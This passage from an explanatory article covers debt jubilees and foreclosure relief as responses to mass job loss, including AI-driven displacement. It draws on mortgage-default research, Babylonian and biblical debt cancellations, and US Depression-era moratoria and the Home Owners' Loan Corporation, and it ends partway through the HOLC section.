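# Debt jubilees as a response to sudden mass job loss: historical cases and economic effects

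## What a debt jubilee is and why losing a job leads to default

A debt jubilee is the cancellation or reduction of the debts of a whole class of people by one public act. Debtors don't file cases and no judge reviews their finances, so a decree covering farm debts relieves every farmer with such a debt, including those who were not in financial trouble. The name comes from the Jubilee Year in the biblical book of Leviticus, but the practice is older. Hudson and Goodhart (2018), in *Could/should Jubilee debt cancellations be reintroduced today?*, date it to Sumer around 2500 BC.

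Several economists called for a modern jubilee during the Covid-19 recession. The same idea comes up when people ask what would happen if AI caused mass displacement, meaning the loss of many jobs in a short time because machines do the work, with no quick return to similar pay. A worker in that position loses the wage and keeps the mortgage. Sooner or later many such workers default, which means that they fail to pay as the loan contract requires. (Researchers who study mortgages usually start counting at two or three missed monthly payments.)

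### Jubilees and other kinds of relief

The term "debt relief" covers measures that do quite different things. A principal write-down permanently cuts the principal, which is the amount a borrower still owes apart from future interest. A bank can grant one to a single customer. In a debt jubilee, a government orders write-downs for a whole class of borrowers. A write-down may or may not lower the monthly payment, and its effects depend heavily on whether it does.

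A payment pause, which lenders call forbearance, lets borrowers stop paying for a time, but they still owe the debt. A foreclosure moratorium is a law or order that stops lenders from seizing homes or farms for a set time. Borrowers still owe each payment when it falls due, but they can't lose the property for missing one until the moratorium ends. Neither measure cancels debt, so neither is a jubilee, though a pause can become one if the government later writes off the skipped payments.

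Individual bankruptcy cancels debts one person at a time, through a court that can check who is really unable to pay. This takes time and legal fees, so it is poorly suited to a month in which a million people lose their jobs.

Inflation reduces the real burden of debts without a decree. If prices and wages both rise by 10 percent, a debt of $250,000 becomes about as hard to repay as one of $227,000 was before. This helps people whose wages keep up with prices, but someone without wages still owes the same number of dollars and has to pay more for groceries.

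### Who bears the loss

Every debt is an asset to its holder, so cancelling it costs the holder money. How much depends on whether the borrower would have repaid. Cancelling the mortgage of a family that would have paid in full costs the holder the whole amount, but a loan to someone who was never going to repay was already worth little, so writing it off mostly recognizes an existing loss.

Lenders bear the first losses from a debt write-off. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans, using $92 from depositors and $8 from its shareholders. A $5 write-off falls on the shareholders, but a $10 write-off leaves the bank unable to repay its depositors in full, so either they lose money or the government covers the shortfall. Savers who have never thought of themselves as creditors can lose money too, because pension funds and investment trusts hold household loans on their behalf.

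Hudson and Goodhart think the ancient jubilees can't simply be copied today, mainly because the creditors are different. A Babylonian king was mostly cancelling debts owed to himself, his officials and the temples. Today banks and funds stand between savers and borrowers, and in Hudson and Goodhart's view, cancelling a whole category of debt, such as all personal mortgages, would bankrupt those institutions at once. Their argument is strong against total cancellation but weaker against a partial write-down, where the outcome depends on how much capital lenders have to absorb losses and whether the state compensates them.

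Taxpayers bear the loss if the state compensates creditors or made the loans itself. A government that cancels student loans it owns pays nothing out, but the repayments it gives up are still a cost to taxpayers, as Education Next's *FAQ* on student loan cancellation points out. If foreign creditors hold some of the debt, part of the loss shifts abroad, and the country can expect lenders there to be more cautious about lending to it again.

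A jubilee can also shrink the domestic credit supply, meaning how much lenders are willing to lend and on what terms, if lenders fear another one. It may create moral hazard, in which people borrow more riskily or don't pay debts they could pay because they expect relief. Hudson and Goodhart, who are sympathetic to the aims of the old jubilees, concede that writing off debts people could repay seems unfair to creditors and that everyone who has already paid resents it.

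### From a lost job to a missed payment

Losing a job can quickly lead to default because benefits replace only some of the lost wage, while the mortgage payment stays the same. The household then has to rely on its liquidity, which is the cash it can get at now to pay bills, as distinct from its total wealth. Many households have little. Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, found that the median American homeowner in default had $518 in cash, bank accounts and similar assets, compared with over $6,000 for the median homeowner with a mortgage.

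A house is wealth that is hard to turn into cash quickly. Selling one takes months, and few lenders will offer a loan against it to an owner with no income. This is why people default even when the home is worth far more than the loan, which would otherwise make little financial sense.

Economists argued for decades about how much job loss contributes to mortgage default. The rival explanation is strategic default, in which an owner who could pay stops paying because the home is underwater (worth less than the loan on it). If most defaults were strategic, relief for the unemployed would not address most of them, and the remedy would be to cut principal until owners had a reason to keep paying.

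Gerardi and colleagues used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US survey that follows the same families over time. Their sample was 7,404 households from the 2009, 2011 and 2013 surveys, which included questions about missed mortgage payments. Only about 3 percent of the sample was in default, defined here as two missed payments. When the head of a household lost a job, the chance of default rose by about 5 percentage points. If the spouse also lost a job, it rose by more than 8 points. The researchers estimate that one job loss has the same effect as a 35 percent decline in home equity, the home's value minus the debt owed on it.

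Carelessness, which could make people both lose jobs and neglect bills, does not seem to explain the link between job loss and default. The results barely changed when Gerardi and colleagues counted only involuntary job losses, such as layoffs and plant closures, and controlled for each person's earlier unemployment. They attribute earlier findings of almost no link to the use of regional unemployment rates, which are a poor guide to whether a particular borrower has a job. When they used state rates instead of each household's own experience of unemployment, the link disappeared from this survey too.

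Their other results are harder to explain by job loss alone. Of the defaulters, 38 percent could have paid their mortgage and still consumed as much as the year before. Other households had less income left after the mortgage than the subsistence level that the US Veterans Administration uses to assess loans. Almost 90 percent of these were paying anyway, as were about 80 percent of those among them with little or no equity.

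Relief for a whole class of borrowers can therefore prevent few defaults relative to the number of people it reaches. Gerardi and colleagues estimate that about 80 of every 100 borrowers in the highest-risk group would pay without help, and that cutting payments for all 100 would prevent only about 10 defaults. But relief also helps families who would otherwise keep up their mortgage by living below subsistence, a benefit that default statistics don't measure.

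The 38 percent figure has not held up well. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, used far better data, which linked 3.2 million JPMorgan Chase mortgages to the borrowers' checking accounts from 2007 to 2015. This let them track income month by month in the year before a default, which they defined as three missed payments.

They could not observe every divorce, illness or layoff, so they used defaults by owners with positive equity as a benchmark. These owners have no motive to walk away, so something else must have gone wrong, and their bank accounts show what a default caused by a "life event" looks like. Around the time of default, their monthly income was lower than a year earlier by 93 percent of a mortgage payment. The drop was 87 percent of a payment among underwater defaulters and about 1 percent among underwater borrowers in general, most of whom never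 defaulted.

If underwater owners were defaulting just because their homes had lost value, their incomes should have looked like those of the general underwater group, nearly flat. They looked almost exactly like those of people in trouble. Ganong and Noel turn this into a share by asking how far underwater defaulters sit along the line from one benchmark to the other:

(87.1 − 0.9) / (92.8 − 0.9) ≈ 94 percent

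So a life event was necessary for 94 percent of underwater defaults, and at most 6 percent were strategic. To split up the 94 percent, they estimated the effect of being underwater by comparing cities where house prices swing widely with cities where prices are more stable. Being underwater raised the default rate by 43 percent, which implies that 30 percent of these defaults would not have happened without it. Subtracting the 6 percent that were strategic leaves 24 percent that required both a life event and being underwater. The remaining 70 percent came from life events alone.

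The survey's finding that 38 percent of defaulters could pay is hard to defend as a count of strategic defaulters. Ganong and Noel ran the same affordability test on the survey's defaulters with positive equity, who had nothing to gain by walking away. About 37 percent of them passed, compared with 39 percent of the underwater defaulters. The test results mostly reflected how imprecise the yearly income and spending figures were.

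The study counts as a "life event" anything that makes an owner with positive equity default, including missing payments on purpose to qualify for easier terms, so the 6 percent does not measure moral hazard. Ganong and Noel mention a mortgage company that began offering generous terms to borrowers in default, after which new defaults among people missing several payments in a row rose by about 10 percent. A government that announced a jubilee in advance, only for borrowers in arrears, could expect a similar effect.

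### Cash, wealth and debt overhang

Relief could help an economy in three ways, and they don't always come together.

A debt jubilee can leave people with more cash to spend. The effect on total spending depends on the marginal propensity to consume, which is the share of an extra dollar of income or wealth that a household spends. Because each dollar of relief is taken from someone else, total spending changes by the difference between what the two would spend. If a laid-off worker spends 90 cents of each freed dollar and the bank's shareholders would have spent 10 cents, then $1,000 of relief adds $800 to spending. Relief for a comfortable borrower who saves the money adds almost nothing.

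A mortgage write-down can also make people wealthier, since they owe less over the coming decades. Homeowners tend to spend more when their housing wealth grows, partly because they can borrow against it. But they still can't borrow if the write-down leaves the home underwater or nearly so. Ganong and Noel (2018), in *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, tested write-downs of this kind in US mortgage relief after the 2008 crisis and found no effect on default or spending where the monthly payment stayed the same.

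The remaining channel is debt overhang, in which debt is so large that extra earnings would go mostly to creditors, weakening the reason to earn or invest. If an owner owes $250,000 on a house worth $200,000 and the lender ends up selling it, the $10,000 that a new roof adds to its value goes to the lender. Canceling enough of the debt makes the roof worth fixing again. Similarly, a worker has less reason to earn more if creditors can take part of any new wage. Hungary's 2015 relief for foreign-currency loans allowed economists to measure the effect of debt overhang.

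Some economists make a related argument about the whole economy, that heavily indebted households cut their spending sharply because lenders force them to pay down debt quickly. Ganong and Noel object in the 2018 paper that mortgages are long contracts, which don't require an underwater owner to reduce the balance faster than scheduled. A large balance need not reduce spending by itself, as long as the household can make the payment.

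### One household

For example, one earner in a family might lose a job just after the family takes out a 30-year, $250,000 mortgage at 6 percent. The payment is about $1,499 a month, of which $1,250 in the first month is interest.

| Relief | Payment this month | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,499 | $250,000 |
| $50,000 off the principal, payment not recalculated | $1,499 | $200,000 |
| $50,000 off the principal, payment recalculated | $1,199 | $200,000 |
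| Six-month payment pause, interest still running | $0 | about $257,600 at the end |

With the write-down but no new payment schedule, the family would finish paying after about 18 years instead of 30 and avoid some $209,000 of payments. But the savings would come only after the loan is paid off, and this month's bill would stay the same. The family may also owe tax on the forgiven debt, because US law treats it as income unless Congress makes an exception, as it did for home loans in 2007.

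Recalculating the payment saves the family about $300 a month. If its income fell by as much as that of the defaulters with positive equity in Ganong and Noel's study, it would be short by 93 percent of a payment, or about $1,390. The $300 would cover roughly a fifth of that shortfall. To close the whole shortfall by cutting principal alone, the lender would have to cancel about $232,000 of the $250,000.

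The pause frees the whole $1,499 at once and costs the lender far less. It is probably the better choice for a worker who is back on similar pay within six months. If the lender then spreads the larger balance over a new 30-year term, the payment comes to about $1,544, or $45 more than before. A worker who has found no job by then, or only one at half the old wage, still lacks the income for the payment, which is now higher, and owes about $7,600 more.

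## Debt cancellations by rulers before 1800

The oldest jubilees known in detail come from Babylonia, in what is now southern Iraq, between about 2000 and 1600 BC. Few households there lived mainly on wages, and the usual disaster was a failed harvest. It left a farmer in a position like that of a laid-off worker with a mortgage, because his income had fallen and his debt had not. Lenders charged 20 percent interest on silver and 30 percent on grain, according to *Law and Trade in Ancient Mesopotamia and Anatolia* (Veenhof 2020). A debtor who fell behind could lose his land, and then his own freedom or his children's.

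Veenhof, a scholar of ancient Mesopotamia, reconstructs one case from a letter of about 1700 BC. A man called Sherum-ili had borrowed a few shekels of silver, when one shekel was a decent month's wage, and had let the lender use his field as security. He expected to receive whatever part of the barley harvest exceeded his debt, but the lender took all of it. Under laws King Hammurabi had published some twenty years earlier, the surplus belonged to the owner of the field. The man who complained to the lender on Sherum-ili's behalf didn't mention those laws. He demanded the barley under a newer decree by Hammurabi's son Samsu-iluna, which required anyone who had collected a debt to pay it back.

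### The edict of Ammi-saduqa

Babylonians called such a decree a *misharum*, or act of equity. The fullest surviving example is the one that Ammi-saduqa, the tenth king of Hammurabi's dynasty, issued after he came to the throne in 1646 BC. These are its main provisions in the English translation by Finkelstein (1969), *The Edict of Ammisaduqa*:

| Claim | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Barley or silver lent at interest | Void |
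| Beer or barley lent by a tavern keeper | Void |
| Goods or silver advanced for a trading journey or joint venture | Still due, but without extra interest for lateness |
| Arrears of shepherds, tenants and tavern keepers to the palace | Void |
| Debtors, wives and children in service to a creditor | Free, if citizens of seven named cities and regions |
| Slaves born in a citizen's household, then sold or pledged | Still slaves |

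Whether a debt was cancelled depended on the purpose of the loan. Rulers cancelled the debt of a farmer who had borrowed barley to feed his family, but a trader who had borrowed barley to sell abroad still had to repay all of it. The distinction reflected a common moral view. According to Observatory's *Debt Forgiveness in the Bronze Age*, people always condemned charging interest on loans to needy farmers.

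Lenders therefore had a reason to disguise one kind of loan as the other, and the king expected them to try. A lender who had disguised an interest-bearing loan as a sale lost his claim if the debtor could produce witnesses. If he claimed that the loan had been a trade advance, he had to pay the debtor six times the amount, and he was put to death if he couldn't pay. A lender was also put to death if he had forced a debtor to pay since the last month of the previous reign and then refused to refund the money.

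Hudson and Goodhart's view that a Babylonian king mostly cancelled debts owed to himself, his officials and the temples fits much of the edict. About eight of its 22 paragraphs deal with arrears to the palace. Many rural debts were unpaid dues, or food that a richer neighbor had advanced to a farmer in distress, rather than loans of money. But the clause on barley and silver also cancelled debts owed to private lenders, who got nothing in return. Veenhof points out that the palace was often writing off claims it could never have collected.

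In one situation, the palace protected merchants from the loss caused by a debt cancellation. Some merchants had taken over debts that dependents owed to the palace, so a shepherd might owe a merchant ten shekels and the merchant owe the palace the same ten. If the king had cancelled only the shepherd's debt, the merchant would have lost ten shekels. So the merchant swore before the gods that he had collected nothing, and the palace reduced his debt by ten shekels. A modern government that cancelled mortgages and compensated the banks would be doing much the same thing.

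### Getting land back

Other kings ordered the return of land to families who had sold it to pay their debts, though Ammi-saduqa's edict has no such clause. Contracts from the time record the results. Moore (2020), in *Redemption in the Old Babylonian Period*, identifies a clay tablet as the first known text of such an order. It dates from the reign of Rim-Sin I of Larsa, a kingdom that Hammurabi later conquered. Rim-Sin ordered the return of property at least three times. Buyers had to give back any house, orchard, riverside field or temple office (a post with an income, which families could sell). A man who had bought a ruin and built a house on it had to supply another ruin.

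The rule about ruins makes sense given how Larsa's merchants were buying up property. One merchant, Iddin-Amurrum, and his father had bought some 20 plots over 45 years and combined them into a single house of about 300 square meters. Historians infer that many sellers were insolvent and had accepted less than their property was worth.

Some sellers recovered their own plots, but few merchants wanted to knock down part of a mansion, and contracts record how they avoided it. Iddin-Amurrum gave one seller a small house in place of a vacant plot, and paid another six shekels of silver. In practice, the edict often forced a correction of the price. Veenhof notes that a family that wanted its land back had to bring a legal claim.

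### Stability, or a problem that kept coming back

In *... And Forgive Them Their Debts* (2018), the economist Michael Hudson argues that these edicts kept Mesopotamian society stable. A king needed free farmers to fight in his army and work on public projects, but a farmer who had fallen into bondage worked for his creditor instead. Without periodic cancellation, in his view, a few rich families would have ended up with most of the land and labor, at the expense of both the farmers and the king.

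Assyriologists accept much of this. Veenhof also thinks the edicts served the palace's interests, and compares them to a safety valve. Scholars question how regular the edicts were, why kings issued them and whether they achieved anything lasting.

The edicts were irregular. Samsu-iluna issued four in a reign of 38 years, and Veenhof puts the average at roughly one every ten years. Many came at the start of a reign, so their timing may have had more to do with politics than with the harvest. Simonetti (2022), in *The Edicts of Debt Remission*, presents the accession edicts as relief for subjects in extreme distress. Gaertner (2008), in *The motives for the mesarum edict of King Ammiṣaduqa*, reviews the dispute over motives and attributes Ammi-saduqa's first edict mainly to ethics and ego. In this she agrees with Fritz Rudolf Kraus, who published the main edition of the text and thought that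 a king's first edict served ideological purposes and only his later ones were emergency measures. If Kraus is right, an edict from the middle of a reign, such as the one in Samsu-iluna's 17th year, is a better precedent for relief after a sudden economic shock.

The disagreement about lasting effects is harder to settle because both sides rely on the same fact, that kings had to keep issuing edicts. Hudson sees the repeated edicts as regular maintenance that worked. Veenhof concludes that the problem "remained basically unsolved", since each edict applied only to existing debts and left interest rates and foreclosure rules unchanged. A farmer whose debts had been cancelled was soon in debt again after another bad harvest. Historians would need a series of records showing how land ownership or bondage changed in the years after an edict to choose between the two readings, and no such series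 survives.

Letters and court records show that officials enforced the edicts. Lenders' archives also contain groups of debt tablets dated within a few years of one another. A lender normally handed the tablet back when the debtor paid, so Veenhof takes these groups to be records of loans that a king had cancelled.

Lenders adjusted to the risk of cancellation. Because an edict cancelled only existing debts, Babylonian contracts often include a note that the parties made them "after the decree", and some lenders may have waited for a decree before lending. Outside Babylonia, some contracts required repayment "even when the king washes away the debts". Kraus thought that such clauses had no legal force and served to intimidate debtors, but Veenhof doubts that people would have kept writing them if they were useless. A lender at Alalakh, in northern Syria, gave up interest in the hope of exempting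 his loan from a cancellation. At Nuzi, a town north of Babylonia, a creditor whose debt servant had gained her freedom demanded another woman to replace her.

### Solon's reform in Athens

Babylonian kings claimed a mandate from the sun god to override private contracts. Athens had no such king in the early sixth century BC, when debt had brought the city close to civil war. Many poor Athenians farmed under obligations to the rich, and creditors could sell defaulters into slavery, sometimes abroad. In about 594 BC the Athenians gave special powers to Solon, a statesman whom both rich and poor trusted.

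Solon cancelled debts and freed Athenians whom creditors had enslaved. The Athenians called this the *seisachtheia*, the "shaking off of burdens". He also banned loans secured on the borrower's person, so a citizen could no longer become a slave by failing to pay. The Babylonian edicts made no permanent change of this kind. Many of the poor had hoped that Solon would also divide up the land, but he refused.

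The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a history from Aristotle's school, includes a story that Solon's friends heard in advance about his plan to cancel debts, borrowed heavily to buy land, and kept it when their debts were cancelled. Solon's enemies may have invented the story. It is an early description of moral hazard, and it shows why a cancellation needs either secrecy or a cut-off date in the past. The scale of the reform is also uncertain, since some ancient writers believed that Solon had only lowered interest and changed the currency.

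In the centuries that followed, the poor in Greece and Rome often demanded cancellation and seldom got it. Rome came closest in 86 BC, after a civil war, when the consul Lucius Valerius Flaccus had a law passed that cut debts by three-quarters.

### The biblical release and the Jubilee

In the Hebrew Bible, debt relief followed a fixed calendar rather than a king's decision. Under Deuteronomy 15, creditors had to release the debts of fellow Israelites every seventh year. The Jubilee of Leviticus 25 came every fiftieth year (or every forty-ninth, on some readings), when families got back land they had sold and Israelite servants went free. Leviticus 25 forbids charging interest to poor Israelites but has no clause that cancels ordinary loans, so the modern phrase "debt jubilee" takes its name from Leviticus and most of its meaning from Deuteronomy.

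Hudson considers the Jubilee's fixed calendar an improvement on the Babylonian system because relief no longer depended on a king's whim and both parties knew when it was coming. A fixed date works well for land. Under Leviticus, a buyer paid according to the number of harvests left before the Jubilee, so a field with 40 harvests to go cost twice as much as one with 20. The sale was in effect a lease, so nobody lost anything when it ended.

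Canceling debts every seventh year, as Deuteronomy 15 required, gave lenders a reason not to lend as that year approached. Someone who lent money in the sixth year stood to lose it in the seventh, and couldn't charge interest to cover the risk because biblical law forbade it between Israelites. Deuteronomy 15 warns Israelites against refusing a poor neighbor because the seventh year is near, but the law set no penalty for those who did.

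It is doubtful that anyone ever practiced the Jubilee. No surviving contract shows anyone obeying or evading it, though this is weak evidence on its own because so few business records of any kind survive from ancient Israel. Later rabbis held that the Jubilee had lapsed because it applied only while all the tribes lived in their own territories.

There is little more evidence for the seventh-year release in the biblical period. Veenhof finds no sign that Israelites carried it out or obeyed the related law in Exodus, which freed debt slaves after six years. The Bible itself contains evidence that they did not. During the Babylonian siege of Jerusalem, owners freed their Hebrew slaves and then took them back. About 150 years later, in the time of Nehemiah, Israelites were still pledging their fields and vineyards and handing over their children for debt.

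### The prozbul

By Roman times, the seventh-year release mattered enough to lenders that they wanted a way around it. Around the beginning of the first century AD, the rabbi Hillel provided one, called the prozbul. According to rabbinic tradition, he did so because people had stopped lending to each other as the release approached.

Before making a loan, the creditor declared in front of judges that he would collect it whatever happened, which let him transfer the claim to the court. Deuteronomy's command to cancel debts in the seventh year is written in the singular, so the rabbis reasoned that it bound individuals but not a body of judges. The debt therefore survived the seventh year, and the creditor collected it through the court.

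The prozbul kept credit available by giving up most of the debt relief. A borrower could again get a loan in the sixth year, but he would have to repay it. The rabbis tried to keep some protection for the poor, but they defined the poor as people without land or buildings, which excluded a farmer who still had his field and stood to lose it.

### Medieval cancellations of debts to Jews

Several medieval European rulers cancelled debts owed to creditors who had little power to resist. Jewish lenders depended on the king for protection, so he could cancel what Christians owed them without angering anyone whose support he needed.

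In 1146 Louis VII of France released crusaders from their debts to Jews. In 1180 Philip Augustus freed Christians from their debts to Jews on condition that they paid him a fifth of the amount owed, and the lenders received nothing. In 1223 Louis VIII annulled debts to Jews that were at least five years old and cancelled the interest on newer ones.

In fourteenth-century Germany, emperors granted debt cancellations as favors to particular towns, abbeys and noblemen, so the beneficiaries were often not poor. During waves of persecution they also cancelled claims that had belonged to Jews who were now dead. In 1385 the towns of Swabia, in the southwest, paid King Wenceslaus 40,000 gulden, and in return he cancelled some or all of their citizens' debts to Jews. Many Jewish lenders then recovered part of their money by paying the town authorities. Wenceslaus ended these recoveries in 1390 with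 a second edict, which covered Bavaria, Würzburg and other southern areas and ordered Jews to abandon every such claim.

In these debt jubilees, rulers chose which debts to cancel by the lender's religion, and hardship had little to do with the choice. A persecuted minority paid for the relief and, in Philip's case, also paid the king's share.

### Japan's cancellation of samurai debts in 1789

In 1789 the Japanese government saw what lenders could do when they had more freedom. The shogun, who ruled the country, paid many of his samurai retainers in rice. Licensed brokers in Edo (now Tokyo) sold the rice for them and lent them money against future payments. By the 1780s many retainers had pledged their income years ahead.

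Matsudaira Sadanobu, the shogun's chief minister, cancelled debts that retainers had owed to brokers for more than about five years and cut the interest on newer ones to 6 percent a year. The brokers lost roughly 1.2 million *ryo*, the gold coin of the time, and then refused to make new loans. Retainers who relied on loans between rice payments suddenly had no cash, and the government had to put up its own money to restart lending.

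After the cancellation, the retainers' stipends still did not cover their spending. They immediately needed to borrow again from the lenders whose loans had just been cancelled.

### Farm income and lenders' own money

These cancellations are a limited guide to relief for people who lose their jobs, partly because most debtors were farmers. Some people worked for wages, and Babylonian landowners even hired harvesters in advance, but most households did not depend on an employer. Cancelling a laid-off worker's mortgage does not bring back the job, but an edict that freed a farmer's son from service or returned the family's field gave back the means of earning a living. The family could be supporting itself by the next harvest.

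Hudson and Goodhart also point out that palaces, temples, merchants and rich individuals did most of the lending. Because these lenders were not banks funded by ordinary households' deposits, the losses from a cancellation fell mostly on the lenders themselves.

Of the debtors in these cases, the samurai of 1789 were the most like modern employees. They lived on fixed pay from a single source, spent more than they received and borrowed against the next payment. But the shogun was still paying their stipends when the brokers stopped lending, so they had not lost their income.

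## Debt relief in the United States during the Great Depression

Between 1929 and 1933, personal income in the United States fell by 44 percent and unemployment rose to about a quarter of the labor force. This makes the Depression the main precedent for relieving household debts during mass unemployment. Between 1929 and 1932, disposable income fell by 41 percent and the value of nonfarm homes by 26 percent, but the debt on those homes fell by less than 7 percent (Coughlin and Wheelock 2008, *Government Response to Mortgage Distress*).

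In 1933 lenders foreclosed on about 1,000 homes every working day, and by one estimate half of all urban home mortgages were delinquent at the start of 1934. Both lost wages and the terms of home loans contributed. Many loans ran for just a few years, and the borrower repaid little or no principal until the whole sum fell due at the end. In the 1920s borrowers usually took out a new loan to repay it. After thousands of banks failed and house prices dropped, even people with steady jobs often couldn't get one. The 30-year mortgages common today don't fall due in one large sum, so some of the defaults of the 1930s would probably not happen in a modern wave of layoffs.

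Farmers' troubles began before the Depression. Crop prices doubled during the First World War and farmers borrowed heavily to buy land, but crop prices collapsed in 1920 and 1921. Annual farm failures rose from about three in every 1,000 farms before 1920 to almost 39 in 1932 (Rucker and Alston 1986, *The Effectiveness of Government Policies to Alleviate Agricultural Distress*). Crowds of neighbors kept outsiders from bidding at farm auctions, and some farmers attacked judges and creditors.

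State governments delayed foreclosures, a new federal corporation refinanced home loans, and Congress cancelled contract clauses that tied debts to the price of gold. Only the last of these measures was a debt jubilee, because a single public act reduced what a whole class of debtors owed.

### How a state moratorium worked

Iowa passed the first foreclosure moratorium of the Depression in February 1933. Coughlin and Wheelock count 27 states that had one within 18 months. Other researchers count 25, mainly because they leave out Arkansas and Oregon, whose legislature passed only a resolution.

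In most states, a lender had to go to court to foreclose. A sheriff then auctioned the property, and the lender often bought it by bidding the amount of the debt. The borrower could still recover the property by paying the whole debt plus costs within a redemption period, commonly a year. Otherwise, the buyer received the title.

Under a moratorium, a judge could postpone the auction or lengthen the redemption period. A few states temporarily banned most foreclosures, but in most states borrowers had to qualify for relief. New York protected only borrowers who had fallen behind on principal but were still paying interest and taxes. Elsewhere, judges usually let a family stay if it paid the lender a rent set by the court. The family still owed the full principal, and interest kept accumulating.

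Judges refused extensions to people who seemed unlikely ever to pay. *The Economic Consequences of Foreclosure Suspensions in the Great Depression* (Drall and Rawcliffe, 2026) describes two farmers' cases. L. E. Julius of Iowa lost his farm at a sheriff's sale in 1934, but he still owned livestock and machinery and had arranged a $7,500 loan from a federal land bank, one of the regional lenders the government had set up for farmers. The court gave him more time. Mary Bukowski, a widow with 200 acres in Minnesota, had paid nothing for five years, owed over $1,300 in taxes and had not tried to refinance her $6,500 mortgage. A trial judge granted her another year, but the state supreme court overturned the extension.

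A worker who had lost his only wage and had no prospect of another would have resembled Bukowski much more than Julius. In Minnesota, fewer than 5 percent of eligible debtors ever applied to a judge, but the moratoria had some effect outside the courts, since lenders who wanted to avoid a lawsuit often made informal deals.

### Home Building and Loan Association v. Blaisdell

The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", and for decades courts had used that clause to strike down laws that delayed foreclosure. A Minneapolis case tested the new moratoria. The Blaisdells, a married couple, lived in three rooms of their 14-room house and offered the others for rent. They defaulted on their mortgage, and in May 1932 the lender bought the house at a foreclosure sale for $3,700.98, the full amount of the debt.

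The couple had until May 2, 1933 to redeem the house. Two weeks before that date, Minnesota passed its moratorium, and a court then extended their deadline to May 1, 1935 on condition that they paid $40 a month, the fair rental value of the house. By then the lender had also paid taxes and insurance, which brought the total to $4,056.39 before interest. The couple's payments would total $960 over the two years and go toward taxes, insurance, interest and the debt. To keep the house, they would have to pay the rest in one sum by the deadline, probably with borrowed money.

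The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Minnesota law in 1934 by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that an emergency does not create power but may give a state reason to use power it already has. The majority accepted that Minnesota faced a real emergency and was protecting the community rather than favoring particular people. It also relied on the law's limited effect on lenders. The debt survived in full, interest continued, the rent compensated the lender for the delay, and the law would expire by May 1935 at the latest. The justices noted that most of the lenders were corporations protecting an investment, and few were homeowners or farmers.

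The majority also said that a state could not use this power to repudiate debts, a limit that still matters for proposals that states cancel private contracts. In 1935 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law that let debtors keep mortgaged property for years without paying interest, taxes or rent. It also struck down a federal law, the Frazier-Lemke Act, which let bankrupt farmers buy back their land at its current value instead of paying the whole debt. In the Frazier-Lemke case, the Court described the state moratoria as essentially a delay, after which the lender would still receive the debt with interest. Congress passed a milder version of the act the same year, and the justices upheld it in 1937.

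### Farms saved and loans not made

Rucker and Alston estimated how many more farms would have failed between 1933 and 1939 without each of the government's measures. They based their estimates on yearly data from 48 states for 1925 to 1939, relating each state's farm failure rate to farm earnings in the same and earlier years, federal lenders' share of farm mortgages, and whether a moratorium was in force.

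| Measure | Low estimate of farms saved | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| State moratoria | 41,000 | 120,000 |
| Federal farm lending | 77,000 | 77,000 |
| Payments and price support for farmers | 28,000 | 81,000 |
| Total | 146,000 | 278,000 |

The low figures come from assuming that the same farmers were in trouble every year, so that a four-year moratorium kept saving the same farms. The high figures come from assuming that it saved different farms each year. Rucker and Alston think the true number is nearer the low end and give a rough total of 186,000 farms saved. On the same assumptions, moratoria saved about 65,000 of these, a little over a third.

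Rucker and Alston found that failure rates stayed lower after the moratorium laws ended, with no rebound from postponed failures. This was probably because farmers used the extra time to refinance, often with a federal land bank, while crop prices recovered. Without refinancing or a recovery, failures might well have rebounded when the moratoriums expired.

Drall and Rawcliffe estimate a much larger number, at least 250,000 farms. They compared counties where many farms had mortgages with counties where few did, in states with and without moratoria, before and after 1933. They checked the result using only 476 counties along the borders between the two groups of states. In the most heavily mortgaged quarter of counties, the moratoria raised the number of farms by about 15 percent, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Rucker and Alston counted failures avoided in the 1930s, while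 Drall and Rawcliffe counted farms still operating later that would otherwise have merged into larger ones. A farm could also survive under a new owner, and Drall and Rawcliffe found almost no effect on whether a farmer was still an owner in 1940.

Alston (1984), in *Farm foreclosure moratorium legislation*, found that private lenders responded to the moratoria by making significantly fewer farm loans in the states that passed them. They also charged somewhat higher interest rates there, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rucker (1987), in *The Effects of State Farm Relief Legislation on Private Lenders*, examined each kind of lender separately in 32 states from 1930 to 1935. Besides moratoria, he included laws that lengthened redemption periods or limited how much lenders could claim after a foreclosure sale.

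These laws cut private lenders' share of new farm mortgages by about 15 percentage points on average across seven regions. Individuals' share fell by 9 points, banks' by 5 and insurance companies' by less than 1. Rucker argues that a rural bank or a retired farmer living on mortgage interest could not easily wait for payment. Insurance companies had loans all over the country, chose safer borrowers and had often been granting extensions anyway. His estimates for banks and individuals are only weakly significant, though they agree with Alston's.

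The effect on interest rates is less certain. Drall and Rawcliffe found that borrowing costs in the most exposed counties rose by roughly 10 percent relative to other counties, so a farmer who would have paid 5.5 percent paid about 6. That is a modest price for keeping a farm, but later borrowers paid it, and they may never have needed the relief. Federal lenders were also expanding quickly and made many of the loans that banks no longer made. Without them, the fall in private credit would have affected farmers much more.

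Drall and Rawcliffe also found that the moratoria kept people on small farms with little machinery and slowed their move into manufacturing, which paid better after the Second World War. In states that passed a moratorium, a farmer's child from one of the counties with the highest share of mortgaged farms was about 5 percent more likely to be working in agriculture in 1950 than one from a county with a typical share. Debt relief after a mass job loss could likewise slow people's move to better-paid work if it ties them to a shrinking occupation. In 1933, however, factories were laying people off, and a family that lost its farm had few places to go. Drall and Rawcliffe say that policymakers could not have foreseen the manufacturing boom.

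Nearly all of this evidence concerns farms. Coughlin and Wheelock knew of no research on whether the moratoria reduced foreclosures on ordinary homes, the question that matters most for laid-off workers.

### The Home Owners' Loan Corporation

The federal government's main measure for homeowners was the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which Congress created in 1933 to buy mortgages already in default. The Treasury supplied $200 million, and the corporation raised the rest by issuing bonds. The government guaranteed the interest on these bonds and, from 1934, the principal.

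A homeowner in default applied to the HOLC, which appraised the house and would lend up to 80 percent of its appraised value, with a limit of $14,000. The original lender gave up the old mortgage in return for HOLC bonds or cash, and the homeowner now owed the HOLC. If 80 percent of the appraised value was less than the old debt, the original lender usually had to accept a loss, although the HOLC sometimes let it keep a second mortgage for part of the difference.

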